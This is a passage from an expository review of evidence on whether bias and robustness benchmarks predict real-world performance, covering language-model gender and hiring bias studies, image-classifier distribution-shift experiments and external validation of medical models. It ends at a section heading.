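Lum and colleagues made a similar comparison for models that write long texts. They contrast "trick tests", their term for benchmarks with contrived scenarios, with evaluations based on Realistic Use and Tangible Effects (RUTEd). They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM, all now several generations old.

Every test concerned gender and used the same 40 occupations, half mostly male and half mostly female. The three trick tests were based on two short tasks. In the first, the model read a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and had to identify who "he" was. In the second, it continued a fragment such as "accountant is", and the researchers compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next.

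For the realistic tasks, the models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a profile of a fictional user of a product, and a short paragraph for someone learning English. Each Llama model wrote 30 texts for each job in each task, and each Flan-PaLM model wrote 64. The researchers counted gendered pronouns to classify each text's character as male or female, and dropped texts that had none.

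Let m be the share of texts about an occupation that have a male character, and f the share that have a female one. The three scores are averages over occupations:

- Neutrality is the average of |m − f|, so a higher score means less balance.
- Skew is the average of m − f, and is positive if the model favors male characters overall.
- Stereotype is the average of the share that fits the stereotype minus the share that goes against it.

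A model that makes 80% of carpenters male and 80% of nurses female scores 0.6 on neutrality and 0.6 on stereotype, but 0 on skew. If it makes 80% of both male, it scores 0.6 on neutrality and skew but 0 on stereotype. The trick tests used the same formulas, with neutrality and skew computed from the sentence fragments. The stereotype score was the probability of the correct answer when the pronoun fitted the stereotype, minus the probability when it went against the stereotype.

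Among the Llama models, the one with 13 billion parameters was the least biased on all three trick tests. Lum and colleagues checked whether it was also the least biased on the same scores in each realistic task. It was the least biased in two of the nine comparisons, neutrality in the language exercises and skew in the bedtime stories. Picking one of the three models at random would give three matches on average. The patterns for Flan-PaLM were similar, though the paper gives no correlation coefficient for either family.

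This is weak statistical evidence. If the nine comparisons were independent, a benchmark that picked at random would get two or fewer matches about 38% of the time, while one that found the right model 60% of the time would do that badly only about 2.5% of the time. But the comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same three models and the same choice. Even with all seven models pooled, a measured correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.75 to 0.75. The experiment therefore gives no support for using these trick tests to choose a model, but it cannot rule out a moderate or even fairly strong relationship.

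Different sample sizes also complicate the comparison between the two families. A model that chose each character's gender by a fair coin toss would score about 0.14 on neutrality with 30 texts per occupation and about 0.10 with 64, because random results rarely split exactly in half. This difference would make the Flan-PaLM models look slightly more balanced.

The least biased models also differed from one realistic task to another. If models rank differently on stories than on personas, no single benchmark can rank them correctly for both. Lum and colleagues conclude that developers need a separate evaluation for each use. They acknowledge that they studied only one type of bias and did not base their prompts on a systematic review of what users ask for.

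### Ranking people for a limited number of places

Even in a realistic task, the choice of metric can hide a disparity. Many organizations use scores to select a few people from a larger pool, where the only score differences that matter are those that affect who is selected. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) tested whether common bias metrics predict who would be selected.

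The researchers tested ten open-weight language models, with 1.1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on two tasks. In the first, the models judged how well résumés fitted four real job advertisements. GPT-3.5 wrote the résumés, and the researchers added names typical of men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. In the second, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries. The researchers then simulated many rounds of selection in which the highest-scoring candidates got the places. They calculated the gap between groups in the share of candidates selected, first among all candidates and then among qualified candidates only.

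The table shows how each bias metric correlates with these gaps. The average score gap is the difference between two groups' mean scores. Jensen–Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance measure how much the two groups' whole score distributions differ. Rank-biserial correlation uses every possible pair with one person from each group. It is the share of pairs in which the first group's member scores higher, minus the share in which the second group's member does.

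| Bias metric | Résumés: all candidates | Résumés: qualified only | Essays: all candidates | Essays: qualified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The first three metrics mostly failed for résumés but did much better for essays. Cyberey and colleagues think the shape of the score distributions explains the difference. Most résumés got high scores and a few got very low ones, while the essay scores were more evenly spread. Suppose three of the four candidates in group A score 0.9 and the fourth scores 0.3, while all four in group B score 0.75. Both groups average 0.75, so the average score gap is zero. Yet if an employer interviews the top three, all of them come from group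 A. The rank-biserial correlation detects group A's advantage. Of the 16 possible pairs with one candidate from each group, the group A candidate scores higher in 12 and lower in 4, so the correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

In the résumé task, more biased models often scored as fairer on the common metrics. The rank-biserial correlation did much better, but it had an advantage because the researchers computed both it and the selection gaps from the order of the same scores. Its success shows that an auditor should choose a metric that matches how the organization will use the scores, but not that the scores would be the same with real applicants.

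### Hiring tests with more realistic prompts

A developer may want to know whether a system that passes a simple bias test will still pass when the prompt looks more like one an employer would write. Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined this for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate nearly eliminated differences in how it treated candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender.

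Karvonen and Marks confirmed this in simple tests. They then kept the same anti-bias instructions and added details such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open-weight ones.

With the added details, interview rates for otherwise identical candidates differed by up to 12 percentage points. These figures are averages over four versions of the anti-bias instruction, and the gap reached 15 points for particular combinations of model, context and instruction. For Mistral Small, an open-weight model, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points. When gaps appeared, they always favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description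 of its culture did not eliminate the gaps in the three commercial models.

The effect of each detail depended on the others. When the commercial models answered only yes or no, adding Meta's details produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models first had to explain their reasoning, but it came back when the researchers added the 10% quota. Karvonen and Marks also checked 63 résumés for which changing the signs of race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

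A different remedy carried over better from simple tests to realistic ones. Karvonen and Marks used simple synthetic examples to find directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to race and gender. If u is such a direction, v is an activation and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u, the adjusted activation is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

This moves every candidate to the same neutral position along u and leaves the other directions unchanged. It cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in the realistic tests of open-weight models. The models lost 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points of accuracy on a general knowledge test. Simple data therefore helped build a remedy, even though simple tests had been misleading about how well the anti-bias instructions worked.

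A later study in Japanese, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), also found that such an instruction had little effect. The researchers converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and paired each one with 12 male and 12 female names. Five models rated the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs at fictional Japanese companies. Female names raised the overall rating by 0.16 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.20). An instruction to disregard name and gender reduced this effect by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance.

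Replacing the names with a placeholder necessarily eliminated the gap, because it made the prompts for male and female candidates identical. It also led GPT-4o to refuse to rate 42% of the candidates without names. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one instruction and did not compare it with a simpler test, so their results cannot show whether realistic details made the instruction fail. A shift of 0.16 points is also hard to translate into lost interviews, because its effect depends heavily on how many candidates are near the cut-off.

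### Strong associations with little effect on decisions

A model can also show bias on a test without showing it in its decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (August 2026), Abdullah X tested whether models that associate certain Chilean surnames with high status also favor people with those names. To measure association, he gave eight models only a surname and had them divide 100 probability points among possible answers about the person's university or secondary school. He then had the same models score 192 fictional applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid, changing the name but keeping the qualifications the same.

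All eight models gave elite surnames more points for high status than common ones, by 6 to 62 points, though for one model the difference could have been due to chance. The effects on decisions were tiny. In five models, the average difference in decisions between applicants with elite and common surnames fell within a margin of 0.10 standard deviations that Abdullah X had set in advance. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but almost no difference in its decisions. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations, at 7 points, but the largest effect on decisions in favor of elite surnames, at 0.095 standard deviations.

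Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. Most effects on decisions were also close to zero, which left little variation to predict. The stronger evidence is that a single model could show a large association and still treat applicants nearly equally, though this may not hold for other prompts. The applicants were synthetic, and Abdullah X did not run the planned checks with repeated trials and English prompts because the project had exceeded its budget.

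The hiring and surname experiments show that bias tests can err in both directions. Relying on the simple hiring tests would have led a developer to miss a disparity, while relying on the surname associations would have led them to expect unequal decisions that mostly did not occur.

### The case for benchmark suites

One response is to test many uses separately. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, assembled 12 datasets covering nine applications, including medicine, hiring, education and chatbots. They turned the results on each dataset into a fairness score *s* between 0 and 1, and gave it a weight *w* of 3, 2 or 1 depending on how severe they judged the potential harm to be. A model's overall result is

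HALF = 100 × (sum of *w* × *s*) / (sum of *w*).

The eight models they tested scored unevenly across tasks. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.77 on movie recommendations but 0.10 on one of the mental-health datasets. In the published scores for the eight models, BBQ, a set of stereotype questions that developers often report results on, has a correlation of 0.88 with fairness in hiring and −0.86 with fairness in classifying court cases. Three small Llama models account for much of this pattern, since they did badly on BBQ and hiring but well on the court cases. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but these figures give no reason to expect that a model that does well on BBQ will be fair in every application.

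The overall HALF score hides such differences because good results in one application can offset bad ones in another. The weights are also a matter of judgment, as Mekky and colleagues acknowledge. For example, translation would deserve a higher weight in a hospital than in a travel app.

Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024), in *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, defend benchmarks but reject using them to rank models by fairness. They argue that no model can be the "most fair" overall, because different applications raise different concerns. They propose carefully chosen suites of benchmarks that help developers understand a model's potential harms and the trade-offs between aspects of fairness. Developers can use the suites this way without combining the results into one score or choosing a best model.

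A benchmark can be less predictive and still be useful for finding problems than it would need to be for ranking models. If a model rejects qualified women more often than qualified men on one set of résumés, the developer has something to investigate, even if the test cannot show how often this will happen elsewhere. The tests still have to include the conditions under which the problem appears. Simple hiring tests alone would have missed the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, while a suite with many association tests could lead developers to investigate differences that never affect a decision. The correlation studies are therefore strong evidence against using general bias scores to choose a model or declare it safe, but much weaker evidence against using a varied set of tests to decide what to examine next.

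### Realistic tasks are still offline tests

None of these experiments measured harm to anyone. Lum and colleagues argue that stereotyped bedtime stories could narrow children's ideas of which jobs are open to them, but they counted pronouns in the stories and did not study children. Karvonen and Marks tested interview decisions that affected no real applicants, and they left out most of a real hiring process, including detailed job descriptions. When a benchmark and a realistic task disagree, at least one of them must be a poor guide to some uses, but the realistic task is not necessarily the better predictor of harm.

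The people who act on a model's output can also change a disparity, as the clerks did in the tax example. Cyberey and colleagues simulated selection strictly by highest score, but they cite earlier experiments in which algorithmic risk scores changed people's decisions and increased racial disparities.

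## Experiments comparing robustness scores with accuracy on new data

Researchers have compared hundreds or thousands of image classifiers to find out whether accuracy on a standard test, or on damaged copies of its images, predicts accuracy on images from another source. The bias experiments usually compared a few dozen models at most. Robustness researchers can compare more because small classifiers take little compute to train and their answers are easy to score.

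### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out images from the same source as its training data (in-distribution) and on images from a different source (out-of-distribution). They then plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy.

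Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, they rescaled both axes with the probit function, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a share into a position on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so a rise from 84% to 97.7% covers the same distance on the graph as a rise from 50% to 84%. On these axes, the points often fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in rescaled out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

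| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object | A repeat of the original collection procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test images with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
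| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Training a model for longer, on more data from the same source or with different settings generally moved it along the line. Pretraining on another dataset sometimes put models on a different line, as it did for the wildlife photographs.

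Miller and colleagues also give a simple theoretical case in which a line appears. Suppose the inputs for two classes form two round clouds in a space with very many dimensions, centred at μ and −μ and with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of

Φ(θ·μ / (σ|θ|)).

In the new data, let the distance between the clouds be α times as large and their spread γ times as large, and let the centres also move in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to θ, so that last change has little effect. This leaves

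Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

which is a straight line with slope α/γ.

If the slope is 0.7, models with accuracies of 80%, 90% and 99% on the standard test score about 72%, 82% and 95% on the new data. Their ranking is unchanged, but the best model's error rate rises from 1% to about 5%. A developer could therefore use the standard test to choose among the three models, but not to confirm that the chosen model meets a promised error rate below 2% on new data.

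Even the ranking is reliable only when models' scores are far enough apart, and a buyer is often choosing among a few good models with similar scores. Taori and colleagues list two models with ImageNet accuracies of 84.78% and 84.76%. On ImageNetV2, the first scored 1.35 percentage points below the trend and the second 0.75 points above it, so the second was about 2 points more accurate on the new test despite being slightly less accurate on the standard one.

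### Separating robustness from accuracy

Effective robustness is the difference between a model's accuracy on shifted data and the accuracy that the trend predicts. For example, EfficientNet-L2, one of the best models that Taori and colleagues tested, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. A typical model with that score would lose 8.6 percentage points on ImageNetV2 and get 79.7%. EfficientNet-L2 lost only 7.5 points and got 80.8%, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

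A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Suppose a developer has a model that scores 80% on standard data and 70% on shifted data. After special training, it scores 65% and 60%. If the trend predicts 54% on shifted data for a model that scores 65% on standard data, the new version's effective robustness is 6 points, but its accuracy on shifted data has fallen by 10 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy on shifted data relative robustness.

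Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, produced a similar result. Taori and colleagues tested variants of one standard network on video frames, counting an answer as correct only if the model also got the neighbouring frames right. The adversarially trained variants averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. Accuracy on shifted data matters more for a release decision than either robustness score.

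Most methods designed to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped most, though by only 1 or 2 points on ImageNetV2, and it did not always help. One model trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below the trend.

### When standard accuracy stops being a guide

In some cases, accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data have no linear relationship. The Camelyon17 dataset contains images of breast tissue from several hospitals, which stain and scan tissue differently, and models must classify each image by whether it includes tumor. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals they were trained on had accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The results still varied widely after they averaged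 ten training runs of each model, so the standard score could not have helped the new hospital choose among these models.

Wide variation in accuracy on new data among models with similar standard scores is another example of underspecification. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) examined how common it is by adapting more than 31,000 image classifiers to new tasks and testing them on 172 pairs of datasets. Accuracy on the new data rose in a clear line with standard accuracy for only some pairs. For others, models with nearly the same standard accuracy performed very differently on the new data, every model did badly on it, or the two accuracies had no clear relationship.

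Standard accuracy was nevertheless the best predictor that Wenzel and colleagues could calculate from a single dataset. Accuracy on data from other new sources was a better predictor and added information that standard accuracy did not provide. A company that plans to sell a tool to many hospitals could therefore learn more by testing it at two or three outside hospitals than by adding more test data from the original hospital.

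Wenzel and colleagues never observed a falling line, in which higher standard accuracy goes with lower accuracy on new data, but a simple example shows how one could arise. Suppose one classifier identifies birds by their shape and is right 90% of the time everywhere. Another relies on the background, which matches the kind of bird in 95% of the training photographs but only half of the new ones. The second classifier is more accurate on the standard test (95% versus 90%) but less accurate on the new photographs (50% versus 90%). The link between background and bird is a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that helps in the training data but does not hold elsewhere.

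Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real data on which models with higher accuracy on familiar examples had lower accuracy on new ones. They took ten tumor classifiers for Camelyon17 that differed only in their random seed, and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every classifier, the retrained versions with slightly higher accuracy at the hospitals used for training had lower accuracy at a new hospital. The pattern was clearer when the researchers used a training method that pushes models to rely on different features, which produced a wider range of accuracies.

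They also showed how earlier studies could have missed this inverse relationship. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten classifiers together, the points formed a vertical band instead of falling lines, similar to the band that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Researchers who keep only the models with the best standard accuracy cannot discover that some of the discarded models do better on other data.

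Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns of varying strength, in which higher standard scores went with lower accuracy on new data, in four of the five other datasets they examined. One was Waterbirds, a set of pictures whose backgrounds usually match the kind of bird. They do not claim to know how common such patterns are, and they chose datasets that researchers already used to study distribution shift. Their results are a reason to hold out some data from another source to decide when to stop training, since the model version with the best standard score may not be the one to release.

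Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relationship. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to what the image showed. With clean labels, accuracy on the standard test and accuracy on new data rose together. When the researchers corrupted the labels with a probability of 0.5, the two accuracies moved in opposite directions among networks that had memorized all the corrupted labels, but still rose together, though less closely, among the rest.

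To memorize a wrong label, a model has to use details that are irrelevant to the task. Each detail may have a tiny effect, but the effects can add up when the data change. Suppose a model gives 200 irrelevant inputs a weight of 0.01 each, and in the new data each input moves by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1, which is enough to reverse any decision made by a margin of less than 1. In a simulation with label noise, larger training sets raised standard accuracy but lowered accuracy on the new data, because they contained more wrong labels to memorize.

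Sanyal and colleagues reversed the relationship in the image datasets only when the data had both noisy labels and spurious correlations. Their satellite experiment deliberately used far more label noise than a carefully checked dataset would have. It shows that the reversal can happen, and developers can check their own data for label noise and spurious correlations.

### Tables of records

Banks, hospitals and public agencies often use models that make predictions from tables of records instead of images. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a natural division between training and new data, and tested 19 kinds of model on them.

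Across all tasks and models, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data had a correlation of 0.81. This figure pools tasks of different difficulty. If every model does well on an easy task and badly on a hard one, on both kinds of data, the correlation will be high even if the standard test ranks the models within each task no better than chance. The figure is therefore weaker evidence that the standard test helps in choosing a model than the image results, which compare models on the same task.

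The loss of accuracy varied enormously. For the best ordinary model on each task, it was:

| Prediction | Change between training and new data | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region of the US | 1.3 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Death in hospital of an intensive-care patient | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability status | 14.5 |
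| Repayment of a home equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Correct answer to a student's next question | School | 34.5 |

Gardner and colleagues included only tasks where a well-tuned model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, so the accuracy gaps do not represent new sites in general.

The gap tended to be larger where the base rate had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. Together, standard accuracy and the change in base rate accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy on new data. This may be partly because accuracy can change with the base rate even when a model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a model correctly classifies 60% of positive cases and 95% of negative ones. If 10% of cases are positive, its accuracy is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 95% = 91.5%. If half are positive, its accuracy is 77.5%.

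Methods designed for robustness reduced the accuracy gap between familiar and new data, but mainly by lowering accuracy on familiar data. None were consistently more accurate on new data than standard methods based on decision trees. A small gap is therefore a poor reason to choose a system unless the vendor also reports both accuracies.

### Artificial corruptions as a substitute for new data

Adding blur or noise to existing images costs almost nothing compared with collecting and labelling images from new sources. Taori and colleagues tested whether evaluating models on altered images could replace evaluating them on newly collected ones. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and calculated effective robustness to each artificial and natural shift. The table shows how effective robustness to artificial shifts correlates with effective robustness to natural shifts among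 models with special robustness training or extra training data.

| Artificial test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Worst of neighbouring video frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Average of adversarial attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| Changed brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
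| Simulated fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |

No single corruption predicted robustness to every natural shift. Robustness to adversarial attacks predicted whether a model would be consistent across neighbouring video frames, which differ only slightly, but not how it would perform on a newly collected set of photographs. Training on a corruption also did not always improve robustness to the natural shift it predicted. Robustness to changed brightness was one of the better predictors for ImageNetV2, yet a model that Taori and colleagues trained on images with changed brightness had slightly negative effective robustness on that dataset.

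These weak correlations are compatible with the nearly perfect line that Miller and colleagues found for foggy images. Models with higher standard accuracy do better on both foggy images and new photographs. But a model that does better on foggy images than its standard accuracy predicts is not much more likely to do better than predicted on new photographs. Wenzel and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on corrupted images added little to forecasts based on standard accuracy, though it was more useful when models were trained on artificial images, such as sketches or simulated scenes, and tested on real ones.

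Test sets of unaltered images chosen for their difficulty can exaggerate how much robustness has improved, because rapid progress on them partly reflects how their designers selected the images. ImageNet-A consists of images that an older model, with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, misclassified. Models weaker than that one scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet corresponded to a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

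In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) responded to the finding about corruptions by arguing that existing collections contained the wrong mixture. For instance, several kinds of noise measure nearly the same weakness and can dominate an average. They grouped 40 corruptions into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and color distortions, according to whether training on one corruption made a model robust to another. They then generated thousands of benchmarks with different mixtures and compared them with five natural shifts, using 21 models.

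Benchmarks with three corruptions from each of the six categories had an average correlation of 0.748 with the natural shifts, compared with 0.668 for benchmarks with three corruptions from each of only two categories. Two widely used existing benchmarks averaged 0.702 and 0.650. But both existing benchmarks predicted results on ImageNetV2 better than the balanced ones did, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

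The correlations Laugros and colleagues report are not directly comparable with those of Taori and colleagues, because they use the plain drop in accuracy without subtracting the drop that standard accuracy predicts. If stronger models lose less accuracy on every kind of shift, that alone would raise all of these correlations. With only 21 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.89. The experiment supports using a balanced set of corruptions rather than a lopsided one, but the improvement over existing benchmarks is too small for corruptions to replace new data.

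### Whether progress on ImageNet reached practical tasks

Developers often take a model trained on ImageNet and train it further for their own task. ImageNet accuracy helps them choose a starting model only if it predicts accuracy after retraining. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) retrained 19 models, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six datasets that experts had assembled for practical purposes.

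Over that whole range, models with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on the practical tasks. The trend was weaker among models above 70%, the ones a developer would consider. The slope in the table is the gain on the practical task, on a scale of 0 to 100, for each extra percentage point on ImageNet.

| Practical task | Slope | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 | 0.17 |
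| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Diagnosing diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

On four of the six tasks, 10 extra points on ImageNet were associated with a gain of half a point or less. The gain was small for satellite images because most models already scored above 99%. Models for eye disease had more room to improve, but choosing one with a higher ImageNet score did little to help. Fang and colleagues improved the agreement between these models and clinicians by at least 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect, by adding training data, using larger images and varying the images more during training. Their best single models reached 0.896, and the winner of a public competition reached 0.936.

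Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found strong correlations between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues point out that all 12, like ImageNet, came from the web. They also found that, for five of the six datasets, predictions improved when they used a model's average score on the other practical tasks as well as its ImageNet accuracy. A hospital choosing a model for eye scans might therefore learn more from each model's results on microscope images and skin photographs than from its ImageNet accuracy.

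### Why benchmarks disagree about the best remedy

Many training methods are meant to stop models from relying on spurious correlations. Benchmarks rank these methods by worst-group accuracy, but the rankings conflict. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that, of 22 methods, the best on the image benchmark Waterbirds was the second-worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. Across all 22, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

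Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for such a benchmark. Ordinary training should produce unequal accuracy across groups, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank methods similarly. ImageNetBG failed all three. MultiNLI, a language dataset that other researchers built for a different purpose, failed the third.

To judge whether two benchmarks pose a similar problem, Bell and colleagues train two versions of a model. One learns in the ordinary way, while the other gives more weight to examples from small groups, which discourages it from using the spurious correlation. They then calculate

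K = log(probability the reweighted model gives to the correct answers / probability the ordinary model gives to them),

using test cases from the worst group. A high K means that the spurious correlation is a large part of what makes the task hard for that group. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. On NICO++, reweighting made predictions for the worst group worse, so its difficulty must come mostly from something else. A method that cures reliance on backgrounds could easily help on the first and be useless on the second.

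The researchers advise calculating K for one's own data and using the method that performed best on the benchmark with the closest value. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as a new problem. Following the advice gave the best or joint best result on five of them. Compared with always using the method that had the highest average over all benchmarks, it changed worst-group accuracy by between −3.6 and +2.2 percentage points, with an average gain of about 0.3 points. The success on Waterbirds was easy because the closest benchmark was a near-copy that the researchers had made themselves.

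The explanation of why benchmarks disagree is more convincing than the proposed solution. Calculating K requires labelled examples from every group, and a developer who has those can usually test several methods on them directly.

### What carries over to language models

The classifiers in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier. Research from the same period on language tasks found a similar mixture of patterns. Teney and colleagues reviewed one study in which standard accuracy and accuracy on new data rose together for question answering, but moved in opposite directions on three benchmarks that test whether one sentence follows from another, where the shifts were more severe. In another study, copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed scored similarly on the standard test but varied widely on a harder one.

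Even drawing the graph is difficult for newer language models. Miller and colleagues noted that pretraining on other data blurs the meaning of "in-distribution". Training data drawn from a large part of the public web may include text like that in both test sets, or the test questions themselves. Developers therefore cannot use the slopes measured for image classifiers to predict how much accuracy a chatbot will lose with new users.

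The idea behind effective robustness is still useful. More capable language models tend to score higher on most tests, so a robustness benchmark may rank them correctly just because it measures general ability. To find out whether the benchmark adds information beyond general ability, an evaluator can forecast performance on a new task from general ability alone, then add the robustness score and check whether the forecast improves for models not used to fit it.

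Rankings based on a single version of a test can also be wrong because language models are sensitive to wording. Suppose two models would average 82% and 80% over all reasonable wordings, and that each new wording moves each model's score independently, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A test with one wording would put the worse model ahead about 32% of the time. Averaging over ten wordings would reduce this to about 7%. The ten versions would also have to resemble what users write. Ten polished paraphrases by one researcher may all leave out the spelling mistakes, incomplete details and mixed languages of real requests.

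## The same medical models tested at new hospitals

The robustness experiments compared many models on research datasets, but a hospital usually has one finished model and wants to know how well it will work on the hospital's own patients. The standard way to find out is external validation, in which researchers run a trained model, unchanged, on records from a place that supplied none of the training data. A held-out test at the original hospital also uses new patients, but the equipment, record-keeping habits and mix of illnesses are the same as in the training data.

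### Two models whose fairness did not carry over

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's performance gaps between patient groups stay the same in a new setting. Their first model identifies skin conditions from photographs, choosing among 26 common conditions and an "other" category. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states, and counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on held-out US cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

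The second model uses the first 24 hours of intensive-care records to predict whether a patient will stay more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on patients in one Boston hospital's general units and tested it on patients in the same hospital's cardiac units. In the general units, accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups, and the model did relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64. In the cardiac units, it did relatively well for them. The gap between men and women grew from 1 point in the general units to 2.7 points in the cardiac units. Fairness can change even between wards of one hospital, and reporting only the size of a gap can hide a change in which group is worse off.

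To find out what had changed, the researchers used conditional independence tests. They first drew a causal graph for each model. For the skin model, age and sex influence which condition a patient has, and all three influence the photographs. For each variable U, they then tested whether

P(U | causes of U, old site) = P(U | causes of U, new site).

They weighted the patients so that the causes of U had the same distribution at both sites, then checked whether the average of U still differed. If it did, the move had changed U in a way that differences in its causes could not explain.

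In the skin data, the patients, their conditions and their photographs all differed between the US and Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the US. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 categories of skin condition were significantly more or less common in Colombia. The photographs differed between the sites even for patients with the same condition, age and sex. For example, among women over 65 with seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the US. The difference in photographs matters most for error rates, which are sure to stay the same within each group only if people with the same condition produce the same kinds of input at both sites.

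In the intensive-care data, the tests detected changes in age, sex, other illnesses and treatments, but no significant further change in laboratory results or length of stay. The reason for admission probably caused many of these differences, but the model did not include it.

Schrouff and colleagues also tried to repair the intensive-care model by adjusting its predictions to equalize error rates across age groups. This cut the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units, the source of the original data, so a developer who checked only that data would have reported a success. But in the cardiac units, the gap rose to 11.4 points.

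The tests are useful for choosing a remedy, but they need outcome data from the new site and a correct causal graph, and they can miss a real change when the sample is small. They also do not measure how much each change contributed to the gap.

### Choosing a model that will be fair elsewhere

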